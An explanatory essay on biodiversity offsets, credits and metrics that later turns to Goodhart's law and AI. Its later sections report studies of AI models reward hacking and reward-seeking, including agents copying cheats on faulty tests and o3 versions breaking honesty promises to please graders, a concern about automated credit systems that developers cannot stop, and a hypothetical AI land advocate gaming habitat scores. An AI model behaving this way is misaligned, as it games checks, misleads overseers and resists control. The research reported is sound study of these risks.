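Groom and colleagues propose a way to price biodiversity without estimating what it is worth. A government first sets an ecological target, such as a lower risk of extinction. Analysts then rank the ways to reach it from cheapest to most expensive per unit of improvement. The price of biodiversity is the cost of the last and most expensive step needed to meet the target. Several governments already price carbon in a similar way, and the British Treasury is considering the idea for its rules on public spending.

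The authors' main example covers threatened species in Europe. It estimates each species' chance of survival from the share of its original habitat that remains:

chance of survival = (remaining habitat ÷ original habitat)^0.25

A species with half its habitat left has about a 0.84 chance of surviving, and one with a tenth left has about a 0.56 chance. The average across Europe is now 0.75. Groom and colleagues then price a project that would replace pristine forest with a plantation, much as Chilean landowners did. The project would lower the European average by 0.0017 percentage points.

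| Target for average chance of survival | Price of one percentage point | Cost charged to the plantation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no further loss) | €70,000 | About €120 |
| 0.80 | €1.5 billion | €2.6 million |
| 0.85 | €8.8 billion | €14.9 million |
| 0.90 | €41.3 billion | €69.5 million |

The price depends on how ambitious the government's target is. If the government aims only to prevent further loss, destroying the forest costs about as much as a pair of shoes, because the model finds land where a small improvement is almost free. The model counts the farm income that owners would give up but assumes that restoration itself costs nothing. A weak target therefore brings back the original problem of treating nature as worthless. Even for a fixed target, the price is uncertain. At a target of 0.90, the plantation's cost ranges from €13 million to €615 million across plausible values of the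 exponent in the survival formula.

Even so, this price has two advantages over the total in the marsh example. If the target is binding, more fish or better flood protection cannot count as progress towards it. Project appraisals still include these services, but separately. People can also check the cost of land and restoration more easily than a survey answer about an orchid.

The target can still be met while some species decline, because the European index is an average and cheap gains for other species can make up for the losses. The cheapest gains are mostly in Spain, Portugal and the Mediterranean. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that biodiversity differs from carbon in this way. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but saving a lizard in Spain does nothing for a beetle in Finland. They suggest separate targets, each with its own price,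 for species and habitats that nothing else can replace. In the strictest version, the price is the cost of replacing the same habitat nearby, which the British government is considering as a first step. Where replacement is impossible, the rule to avoid damage has to apply instead.

The price also works only if somebody pays for the restoration. Groom and colleagues want governments to take responsibility for meeting biodiversity targets, as Britain has for net zero emissions. Otherwise a ministry could enter €69.5 million as a cost in its appraisal, approve the plantation because the benefits are larger, and never spend the money on habitat.

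## Paying for species counts: indices, credits and automated monitoring

England's habitat scores did not reliably identify the fields with more beetles and other ground-living animals, so an obvious remedy is to count the species themselves. Governments already track species through global indices, and landowners in a new market for biodiversity credits earn money when surveys find more of them. A direct count avoids having to infer from the vegetation which animals are present. But somebody still has to decide which species matter, and the survey has to identify them correctly.

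### The Red List Index as a target

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species into categories by extinction risk. The Red List Index turns those categories into a single number for a group of species, such as the world's birds. Each species scores 0 if it is of least concern, 1 if near threatened, 2 if vulnerable, 3 if endangered, 4 if critically endangered and 5 if extinct.

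Red List Index = 1 − (sum of scores ÷ (5 × number of species))

The Red List Index is 1 if every species is of least concern and 0 if all are extinct. In 2011 the ecologist Adrian Newton applied Goodhart's law to it, warning that it could stop being a useful measure once governments adopted it as a target.

Four species, one each in the least concern, near threatened, vulnerable and critically endangered categories, have scores that add up to 7, which gives a Red List Index of 0.65. Moving the near-threatened species to least concern raises the index to 0.70, and so does moving the critically endangered one to endangered. Saving the critically endangered species from extinction is also worth 0.05, because its loss would lower the index to 0.60. An agency that wanted a higher index would fund the cheapest step, which might mean neglecting the species closest to extinction. It would also have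 no reason to help a common bird whose numbers fell from 10 million to 9 million, since the bird would probably stay in the same category.

The agency could also try to influence the listings. The index is supposed to include only genuine changes in a species' extinction risk. If a new survey shows that a frog was always more common than people thought, assessors correct the earlier values and record no improvement. Somebody has to decide which changes are genuine, and an official under pressure might count doubtful improvements but dismiss doubtful declines as corrections to the data.

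These are all predictions. Governments have since made the index an official indicator for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and for the global biodiversity framework of 2022, so the conditions Newton worried about now exist. But nobody appears to have documented a case of distorted listings. One reason may be that the people who assess species are mostly not those whose performance the index is used to judge. *What is a unit of nature?* (Wauchope, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2024) describes the Red List as the work of a global network of thousands of scientists.

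### How species richness misleads

Species richness, the number of species in an area, is easier to explain than an index of extinction risk and much more common in research, but it treats every species alike. A surveyor might count 100 birds on a heath, and 100 again some years later, after gardens and trees have spread across it.

| Birds counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dartford warbler, a heathland specialist | 40 | 0 |
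| Meadow pipit | 40 | 20 |
| Stonechat | 20 | 20 |
| Robin | 0 | 20 |
| Blackbird | 0 | 20 |
| Wood pigeon | 0 | 20 |
| Species richness | 3 | 5 |

Richness has risen by two-thirds, although the heath has lost its specialist and gained three birds that live in almost any English garden.

Fletcher, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, point out that richness also responds unequally to gains and losses, rising as soon as a new species arrives but falling only when a species disappears completely. Richness can therefore hold steady or rise while most species are declining.

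Species richness can also fall when a project succeeds. Fletcher and colleagues reanalysed 33 years of bird records from abandoned farmland in north-east England, where the aim was to restore woodland. Woodland birds increased in both species and numbers. Total richness still declined because farmland birds left, so a landowner paid for richness would have lost money by achieving the goal.

In Ghana, richness favours the wrong farming policy. Low-yield farmland there holds more bird species per square kilometre than high-yield farmland. But low-yield farms need more land to grow the same food. If they supplied the whole region, almost half of the bird species would have populations at least 50% smaller than if the region were all forest. If high-yield farms grew the same food on less land and the rest stayed forest, no species would fall that far. (This assumes that somebody actually keeps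 the spared land as forest.)

Fletcher and colleagues advise surveyors to track individual species, estimate how many of each there are, and choose species that fit the project's aim. Another option is to give rare species more weight. The IUCN UK Peatland Programme's *Biodiversity Crediting Roadmap to Completion* (2026) describes a credit method that gives critically endangered species a weight of 5 and species of least concern a weight of 1. This helps, but if a scheme added up the weights, six newly arrived common species would still outweigh one critically endangered species. Many British invertebrates also have no official threat status, so it is unclear what weight to give them.

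### From a sensor record to a certificate

A biodiversity credit is a certificate, usually bought voluntarily, for a measured improvement in biodiversity. Plan Vivo, an organisation that certifies conservation projects, sets out one of the more detailed methods in its *Methodology and Data Protocol* (2026).

For every survey, an algorithm picks new random points in each habitat. At least once a year, the project records four or more groups of species, which on land must include birds and low-growing plants. Every record must be digital, such as a photograph or a sound file, and include the time, place and serial number of the device. Machine-learning models or human experts label each record with a species, and experts check the labels. An approved outside company then calculates five measures and adds up their percentage changes. The last column below shows invented results for one year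 at an invented site.

| Measure | What raises it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Species richness | More species | +5% |
| Species diversity | More species, or more even numbers of each | +6% |
| Taxonomic difference | Species that are less closely related | +1% |
| Habitat health | Vegetation that looks more evenly green from space | −2% |
| Habitat connectivity | Larger, better-connected patches of natural habitat | Measured every five years |
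| Total | | +10 points |

Each point earns one restoration certificate per hectare, so 10 points on a 100-hectare site earn 1,000. Plan Vivo's *PVBC Calculation Protocol* then deducts certificates for any damage the project has pushed elsewhere and holds back 20% as a reserve. If there was no such damage, the landowner has 800 certificates to sell.

The diversity measure is an "effective number of species":

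diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each species' share of the individuals counted. Diversity is 5 when five species are equally common, and close to 1 when one of the five makes up nearly all the individuals. On the heath, diversity rises from 2.9 to 5.0. Taxonomic difference rises too, because a pigeon is only distantly related to the songbirds. All three species measures would reward the loss of the warbler.

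Plan Vivo has safeguards. Invasive species and common livestock do not count, and land deliberately cleared in the past ten years is not eligible, which removes an obvious incentive to clear land and then earn certificates for restoring it. A label shows buyers how many globally threatened species live on the site, but it does not change the number of certificates. If a threatened species lives in one small corner of the site, surveyors may visit that corner every year. A review panel looks at those records, but they stay out of the score because the statistics require randomly chosen survey points. The rarest species on a site may therefore depend on the panel's judgement.

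Plan Vivo adds up year-on-year percentage changes, so a rise in species and an equal fall do not cancel out. If a site's richness climbs from 20 species to 30 and later drops back to 20, the changes are +50% and −33%, and its total is +17 percentage points even though it has the same number of species as at the start.

Sites that are important for threatened species or plants can also earn certificates for staying as they are. They receive 20 per hectare each year if the score holds, 18 if it has fallen by ten points, and none if it has fallen further. A site of 1,000 hectares earns 18,000 certificates if its score has fallen by ten points and none if it has fallen by eleven, so a small error in the data near that threshold could gain or lose the site all 18,000.

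### Which labelling errors matter

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied 33,403 expert-checked camera-trap records from Kenya. Errors in the original labels had inflated the diversity score by 65%, from 4.94 with the corrected labels to 8.16.

The 65% error does not necessarily mean that anyone overpaid by 65%, because Lin and colleagues did not calculate a payment and Plan Vivo pays for changes in the score rather than its level. If the same errors inflated every survey equally, they would largely cancel out. Payments could be wrong if the errors changed between surveys, for example because a project switched to a different classifier. If experts had corrected the first Kenyan survey but not an identical second one, diversity would have appeared to rise by 65%.

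The overall error rate is also a poor guide to how much the errors change the score. Lin and colleagues give the example of cattle labelled as a lion, which adds a rare species, whereas confusing two common and closely related species may hardly matter.

| Error | Richness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One picture of a cow labelled "lion" | +33% | +0.7% |
| Fifty impalas labelled "gazelle" | No change | +1.0% |

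A single cow mislabelled as a lion changes species richness far more than fifty misidentified antelopes do. The error also raises taxonomic difference, because lions are only distantly related to the other three species. The cow would not have counted if it had been labelled correctly. On a site with 50 species, the error would add only 2% to richness, but that would still earn two certificates per hectare from one photograph if the change passed Plan Vivo's statistical checks.

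Diversity is less sensitive to a single record, but it also gives more weight to rare labels. In the audit method that Lin and colleagues propose, a record's weight is roughly ln(1/p), where p is its species' share of all records. The weight is about 0.7 if the species makes up half of the records and 6.9 if it makes up a thousandth.

### What an audit can guarantee

Experts cannot recheck every photograph, so the audit method chooses which ones they see. It groups records by label and camera, and uses the corrections so far to predict how experts would change the rest. It then samples more heavily from the large groups where corrections could change the score most. It gives less weight to corrections of records that were more likely to be chosen, so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias the result. After each review, the method rules out scores that the evidence contradicts, and the auditor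 stops when the remaining range is narrow enough.

With 95.5% confidence, the range contains the score that a full expert review would have produced. This holds whatever the pattern of errors and whenever the auditor stops. Poor predictions only make the audit slower. On the Kenyan data, the method typically needed 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, while an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021. Estimating diversity to within 5% took 1,625 reviews, about one record in twenty. A shortcut that relies on a statistical model needed only 250. Its range contained the true score at the stopping point in 96 of 100 trials, but it contained the true score at every check along the way in only 71.

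The guarantee covers only the labels on the records that a project submits. An auditor could certify every label and still miss cameras that the owner had placed beside a water hole, or photographs that the owner had deleted. The method also depends on the experts being right. Lin and colleagues tested it on the error rate and on diversity, but not on richness or taxonomic difference, the measures that a single false lion affects most. For those two measures, it would help if experts also checked every record of any species that appears only a few times. This would catch false lions with little extra work, but it would miss real lions labelled as cattle.

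### Noise and cause

Even with perfect labels, a credit scheme would still have to detect a change in biodiversity and attribute it to the project. Wauchope and colleagues reviewed the methods that credit schemes had published by July 2024 and found deep uncertainty at every stage, from measurement to attribution.

Animal numbers vary greatly from year to year, and surveys miss many of the animals present. Butterfly trends, for example, show up only in long data series. A scheme that pays for short-term changes therefore risks what Wauchope and colleagues call "commodifying noise". Only a few schemes had rules to prevent this. Plan Vivo's current rules count an early change only if it falls outside a 95% confidence interval. From the fifth year, they count a change only if there is a significant trend over five years.

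These tests remove much of the noise, but projects can choose when to issue certificates. An owner who waits for an unusually good year to issue them will tend to sell certificates that reflect some luck as well as real gains. This is the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and it is unclear whether the 20% reserve covers it.

Attributing gains to a scheme is harder. Almost every restoration scheme that Wauchope and colleagues reviewed used the site's starting state as the counterfactual. Such a scheme would have credited Victoria's offsets with the regrowth after the drought, and would also pay landowners whose fields were recovering anyway.

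Plan Vivo avoids comparison sites because, it says, outsiders can hardly verify how they were chosen and many places have no good match. The carbon developers who compared remote forests with accessible ones show that this concern is reasonable. But comparing a site with its own past can be just as misleading. Carbon researchers could check developers' baselines because satellites record forest loss almost everywhere. No such record exists for beetles or bats, so checking biodiversity credits in a similar way would require surveys of land outside the projects, and few schemes pay for any.

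Wauchope and colleagues conclude that credits can do good only if buyers treat them as contributions to nature, not as offsets for damage. A worthless credit would then waste money, but nobody could use it to justify the loss of a habitat.

### Gaming and automatic payment

Nobody seems to have documented a case of gaming a biodiversity credit. Wauchope and colleagues treat it as a risk and cite actual cases only from carbon markets and offsets. They describe two likely methods. A project could choose measures that are about to improve anyway or, in schemes that score a site against an ideal state, set the ideal too low. For example, a site that goes from 10 species to 15 gains 17% of the ideal if the ideal is 30 species, but 25% if it is 20.

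The lack of known cases of cheating is weak evidence of honesty, because the schemes are new. The carbon certifier Verra (2025) launched its nature credits in October 2024 and opened certification to all projects only in January 2026. Evaluators took years to expose the inflated baselines in forest carbon projects, even though they had much better data than is available for nature credits.

Automation could make monitoring cheap enough for many more projects, but it could also remove the people who might notice something odd. Millard, Barzin and colleagues, in *Autonomous biodiversity credits on the horizon?*, consider credits that an AI agent would measure and pay out with no human involved. They found no such credit when they searched in October 2025, but two schemes, MERIT and GainForest, appeared to connect remote monitoring to automatic payment. Millard and colleagues worry that a developer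 might be unable to stop such a system once its software was running on many computers, even if rising credit prices were pushing farmland out of food production. They recommend that developers keep the ability to cancel a credit and that a person take part in at least one step. If that person checked the photograph whenever a new species appeared, they could prevent a certificate from being issued for the cow.

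## Theory and experiments on optimising an incomplete measure

Every score in the offset and credit schemes leaves something out, but pursuing an incomplete score does not always do harm. The owners of the Ambatovy mine pursued hectares of forest and saved a good deal of it, while Chile paid for hectares of plantation and lost native forest. The outcome depends largely on how much raising the score damages features that nobody scores, and a model with only two features can show how.

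### Two features and one score

A land manager has 100 units of effort to divide between a scored feature, p, and an unscored one, i. On a meadow, p might be the cover of native plants and i the condition of the soil. Each feature's level equals the effort it receives, and

true value = √p + √i

The square roots mean that each extra unit of a feature adds less than the one before.

| Scored feature (p) | Unscored feature (i) | True value |
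|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The score rises in every row of the table, but true value rises only until the manager splits the effort evenly, then falls. At 80/20 the score has quadrupled and the meadow is worth the same as at the start. Moving one unit of effort from i to p adds about 1/(2√p) to true value and removes about 1/(2√i). At 20/80 the gain is 0.11 and the loss is 0.06, and at 80/20 the figures are reversed.

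A higher score therefore signals a gain in true value on a site where people have neglected the scored feature, and a loss where they have already favoured it. The result also depends on where the extra effort comes from. If the manager raises p from 20 to 40 by cutting waste and leaves i at 80, true value rises to 15.3, more than any split of the original 100 units could achieve. But a manager who puts everything into p would need 180 units to match the starting value.

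The damage at 100/0 depends on how well one feature can substitute for the other. If true value were p × i, the same moves would raise it from 1,600 to 2,500 and then reduce it to zero. Some parts of an ecosystem depend on each other in this way. For example, a marsh with all the right plants will not last long without water.

### A theorem about objectives that omit something

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general result. They assume that:

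- People value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up.
- The AI system's objective mentions only some of the attributes and rewards an increase in each of those.
- The system keeps improving its objective towards the highest level possible and has no other connection to what people value.

If the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and putting the freed resources into a scored one, so it would not have settled.

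This may be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, the system will eventually take the world below any minimum standard people choose. This holds for every method of optimisation and every choice of scored attributes that omits at least one.

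The proof starts with the highest-scoring state that meets the standard. From there, the system could raise the score further by sacrificing a little more of an omitted attribute. The highest possible score is therefore above that of any state that meets the standard, so a system that keeps approaching it must eventually fall below the standard.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the first of those conditions to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value people gain from a little more of it, relative to the resources it uses. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The meadow model has this property, but its unscored feature cannot fall below zero, so the true value stops falling at 10.

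Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can score only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the site eventually becomes worse than it was at the start.

### What the remedies require

One remedy in the paper is to forbid the system from changing any attribute the measure omits. Every gain in the score is then a real gain, as when the land manager cuts waste and leaves the soil alone. This is hard to do because the system has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed.

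People could instead revise the objective at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this guarantees nothing if the system is wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score before anyone can react. The only safe instruction would be to switch the system off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient system, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as doing so raises the score. People can then reward whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, and small steps will reliably improve the outcome. For the meadow, people would reward p until it reached 50 and then reconsider.

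This requires people to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those outside the score. Someone has to keep testing the soil even though the manager earns nothing for it. The system must also change the world only slowly between reviews and must not obstruct changes to its objective.

People can use both remedies by rewarding a combination of the most and least sensitive attributes at each review, while the system holds all the others constant. Given enough reviews, this leads to the best state the resources allow, whereas either remedy alone guarantees only an improvement.

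### How well the assumptions fit land

NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but its reviewers questioned how far the results apply to real settings, according to the conference's published summary of their reviews. Some of the paper's assumptions fit land management better than others.

Limited resources are a realistic assumption, since a hectare planted with scrub cannot also be a reedbed. Diminishing returns are plausible, because the tenth neutral grassland in a parish probably adds less than the first. But the features of a habitat often improve together. Blocking the drains in a damaged peat bog, for example, can help mosses, wading birds and carbon storage. On degraded land, a manager may be able to raise a score for a long time before anything else suffers. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only where the process ends.

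More of an attribute is also not always better. American builders dug ponds that stayed flooded all year, when a marsh that dried out each summer would often have been more natural. The model can represent this if the attribute is closeness to the natural water level rather than the amount of water, but then somebody has to know the natural level.

Most people who try to raise a nature score also stop early. An English developer has little reason to go beyond the required 10% gain, and a landowner stops when the next unit would cost more to create than it sells for. The theorem therefore applies best to a system with large resources and an instruction to raise the score as far as possible, and it does not imply that any particular scheme will ruin its land.

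In other ways the model is too optimistic. It assumes that a later objective can restore whatever an earlier one neglected, but if an unscored beetle species dies out between two reviews, no revision will bring it back. It also assumes that the scored attributes really improve, whereas much of the credited gain in the carbon and averted-loss schemes never happened. Finally, the model leaves out landowners and developers, who might respond to the score for their own purposes.

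### Picking the site with the best score

Even a score that omits nothing is open to regressional failure, because survey errors help to decide which site comes top. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, then on average

true advantage = apparent advantage × (variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors))

With equal variances, the true advantage is half the apparent one, as before. The table shows the effect of searching more sites when true values and survey errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points. In the last column, one survey in a hundred also contains a blunder that adds 100 points, such as a wrongly identified habitat.

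| Sites surveyed | Top site's apparent advantage | Its true advantage | True advantage with occasional blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | 11 |

With ordinary errors, a wider search still finds better sites, although the exaggeration in the winner's score grows from 11 points to 23. With occasional blunders, surveying a thousand sites is hardly better than surveying ten. About ten of the thousand sites are badly mismeasured, and the winner is almost always one of these. It appears to be about 120 points better than average, so the search looks far more successful than before.

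Errors with a truly heavy tail are worse, because a wider search keeps turning up larger ones. If true values have no such tail, the top-scoring site's expected advantage eventually shrinks towards zero as the search widens, because an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a large error than from an exceptional site. But if a few sites really are exceptional and the errors are modest, a wide search will find them.

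A regulator can learn which case applies by surveying the winning sites again. The sites were not chosen using the new survey, so its result does not exaggerate their value in the same way. Averaging four independent surveys before choosing would also raise the share of the apparent advantage that is real from a half to four-fifths. Neither step helps if every survey repeats the same mistake, for example because the same software misreads the same kind of field.

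### From reward models to reward-seeking

Most experiments on how AI systems pursue a flawed score use text or computer code, so they are only indirect evidence about ecosystems. Experimenters can score a programming task within seconds and know the right answer, whereas a wood takes decades to grow and people may disagree about whether it has succeeded.

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens as a system optimises a proxy harder. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work alongside the literature on Goodhart's law. They used one AI model in place of a human judge and trained other models to imitate its ratings. When they optimised a language model's answers against one of these imitators, the imitator's ratings kept rising, but the judge's ratings rose and then fell, much as true value does in the meadow model. The language models they used are now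 several generations old.

More recent work examines whether a system learns to aim at the score itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse. A reward-hacking system earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking system works out what will earn a high reward and does that. Software controlling a boat in a racing game, in a well-known example, hacked its reward by driving in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of reward. A programming model that could cheat, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking. It behaves exactly as its designers wanted, so observing its behaviour would not reveal that it is seeking reward.

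Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to reveal it. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour a grader rewards. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

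| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version did whatever it believed the grader wanted, even when the company's leadership wanted something else. The same trend appeared, with varying strength, across 14 coding tests in which the disagreement was only about style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that it had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more suggestible.

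Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat had a similar effect, increasing its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Reading a model's written reasoning would catch only some of this behaviour. In one set of tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in about 31% of transcripts but acted to please it in about 40%.

The versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so the results do not describe the model that OpenAI released. Reinforcement learning may not generally produce reward-seeking. The LessWrong user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it is stronger evidence against the finding being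 general than against the o3 result.

### Why training might favour it

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a similar framework based on the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its tests on small language models, traits associated with high reward became more common, those associated with low reward became less common, and a trait that appeared in none of the models' attempts could not change.

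Suppose a model considers what the grader wants in 20 of its 100 attempts at a task. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.7, and the others average 0.5. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average reward, the share in which the model considers the grader rises from 20% to 26% after one round and passes 90% after eleven. This happens even if considering the grader only accompanies whatever causes the higher reward.

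*Physics of RL* also hypothesises that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. A trick that adds 0.2 to the reward in one kind of task out of ten adds only 0.02 on average, while a habit that adds 0.1 in every kind still averages 0.1. In the paper's deliberately simple mathematical model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even when it is very rare at the start.

This complicates an obvious remedy for a flawed score, training the system on many scores so that it cannot specialise in the faults of any one. Such training might remove the specialised tricks but still leave a system that looks for whatever the current score rewards.

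### How cheating spreads between agents

Cheating can arise in ways other than training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents whose underlying models did not change. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by passing the test with a method the instructions forbade.

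Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents (44%) cheated, although the rule against cheating remained. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of these, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat that had passed the tests.

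Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid considers two explanations, and both probably contribute. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same code much more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected". The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why so many copied a rejected cheat.

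Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. In small teams with one cheater, a single warning cut the number of cheats from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record.

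The behaviour was not universal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. In the large networks, cheating stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. Every task had an obvious fault and an explicit rule against exploiting it. A habitat score seldom has either, and a landowner who sows the grassland that earns the most units breaks no rule.

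*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* comes somewhat closer to that situation. In its experiments, language models trained in four games with hidden loopholes, including one built around a proxy metric, and often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Planning reserves by machine

Conservation planning offers a more direct test than code. In 2022 Silvestro and colleagues described CAPTAIN, a system that uses reinforcement learning in simulated landscapes to choose which areas to protect on a limited budget. It saved more species from extinction than a simple policy of protecting the areas with the most species. Researchers can count every surviving species in a simulation, so they can reward the system for the same outcome they use to judge it. CAPTAIN's success is good evidence that an AI planner can do well with a suitable objective, but not that it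 would do well with an incomplete one. Researchers could test that by training the same planner to maximise habitat units and then counting the species that survive.

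## What an AI advocate for nature would probably do with these scores

Nobody appears to have put an AI system in charge of real land and made a habitat score its objective. The closest evidence is what people did when they stood to gain from raising such a score.

| Scheme | Score | Where score and ecosystem parted | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wetlands | Credits, roughly acres adjusted for type and work | Credits for improving existing wetland let total area fall | Developers and bank owners |
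| Victoria | Habitat hectares | Most of the protected woodland was in little danger | Developers, and landowners who would have kept their trees anyway |
| New South Wales | Hectares, later credits | Forecasts assumed nearly four times the real rate of loss | Developers, who could clear at once |
| England | Biodiversity units | Units favoured easy grassland and did not reliably track ground-living invertebrates | Sellers of easy grassland |
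| Ambatovy, Madagascar | Hectares of forest saved | Forest area came close to the target, but nobody could measure the effect on species | The mine, while local people lost access to forest |
| Chile | Hectares of plantation | Some plantations replaced native forest | Plantation owners |
| Forest carbon | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Most of the claimed savings never happened | Project developers and certifiers |

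Many of the people in the last column broke no rules. They looked for the cheapest way to earn what was counted under the scheme, and an AI system with the same objective would do the same, probably more thoroughly.

### An advocate with land and a budget

Suppose a conservation trust owns farmland and woods in several districts and appoints an AI advocate to manage them. The advocate can plant, trade land, commission surveys and agree to development on the trust's land. The trust tells it to maximise biodiversity units. England's formula sets how many units habitat is worth, and the advocate also earns units for averted losses, as landowners do in Australia. This combination is artificial, but it lets one example cover the temptations that several schemes create.

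The confidence levels below are rough judgements about a capable system that really does pursue the total and has no other rules to follow.

| Prediction | Main kind of Goodhart failure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It turns most cropland into easy grassland | Extremal | High |
| It neglects species outside the formula | Causal | High for neglect, moderate for harm |
| It buys protection for land under no threat | Regressional | High |
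| It prefers pessimistic baselines | Adversarial | Fairly high |
| It classifies doubtful sites favourably | Adversarial | Moderate |
| It accepts irreversible losses for forecast gains | Regressional | Moderate |
| It lobbies over the scoring rules | Adversarial | Low |

### Grassland everywhere

Say the trust has 1,000 hectares of cereals. Turning all of it into good neutral grassland would add about 6,400 units. An ecologist might prefer 400 hectares of neutral grassland, 300 of lowland meadow and 300 of reedbed, but that mixture would add only about 5,100. The advocate would choose the grassland, or perhaps mixed scrub, which would add the same number.

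People already lean this way in England, where neutral grassland makes up almost half the area promised in the off-site market. The advocate would probably lean further, because the higher price that a rare meadow unit might fetch wouldn't matter to it unless it sold some units to pay for more. According to Miles and colleagues, English landowners may also earn money from woods through a voluntary carbon market, and from some wetlands through a scheme that deals with nutrient pollution. Those payments draw some land away from grassland, but they wouldn't add to the advocate's total. An obedient AI could therefore produce a more uniform landscape than farmers trying to make money.

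The failure is extremal because the score may be a fair measure of the first hectare of new grassland but not of the thousandth. A human manager who works partly from habit would leave some variety by accident, but a stronger optimiser would find and remove it.

### Species that earn nothing

The advocate would have little reason to look for beetles, since a survey costs money and earns no units. It would also clear the scrub and sow the bare patches that some invertebrates need, since both lower a site's score on England's condition checklist. That would be a causal failure. A manager who likes warblers might leave an untidy corner and accept the small loss of units, but a stronger optimiser would find every such corner and tidy it.

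It is less certain that wildlife as a whole would suffer. A cereal field is poor habitat for most species, and many would do better in the new grassland. The formula counts a mature wood in full but discounts one that has yet to grow, so the advocate would usually keep its old woods. It would mainly harm places that have rich wildlife but low scores, such as overgrown factory land.

### Buying land that nobody wants

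Victoria's averted-loss credits went largely to woodland in little danger, and an AI advocate would buy more of the same, partly because of price. *Priorities For Public Investment Related to Voluntary Biodiversity Credit Markets* (Doole, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) points out that land at real risk of development costs more than land at little risk, although protecting it does more good. *Biodiversity Offsets in New Zealand* (Brown and Penelope, 2016) describes growing concern in that country about offsets that protect marginal land unsuitable for development.

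Suppose the scheme assumes that every unprotected wood loses 2% of its area a year, and the advocate has $10 million to spend. The prices and real risks in this example are invented.

| Purchase | Area | Credited saving over 20 years | Real saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote hillside at $1,000 a hectare, really losing 0.1% a year | 10,000 ha | 3,320 ha | 200 ha |
| Valley woods at $5,000 a hectare, really losing 4% a year | 2,000 ha | 660 ha | 1,120 ha |

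The hillside earns five times the credit but saves less than a fifth as much forest. The advocate can make this mistake without knowing the real risks. Land that nobody wants to farm or build on is cheap, so an advocate seeking the most credit per dollar would choose it.

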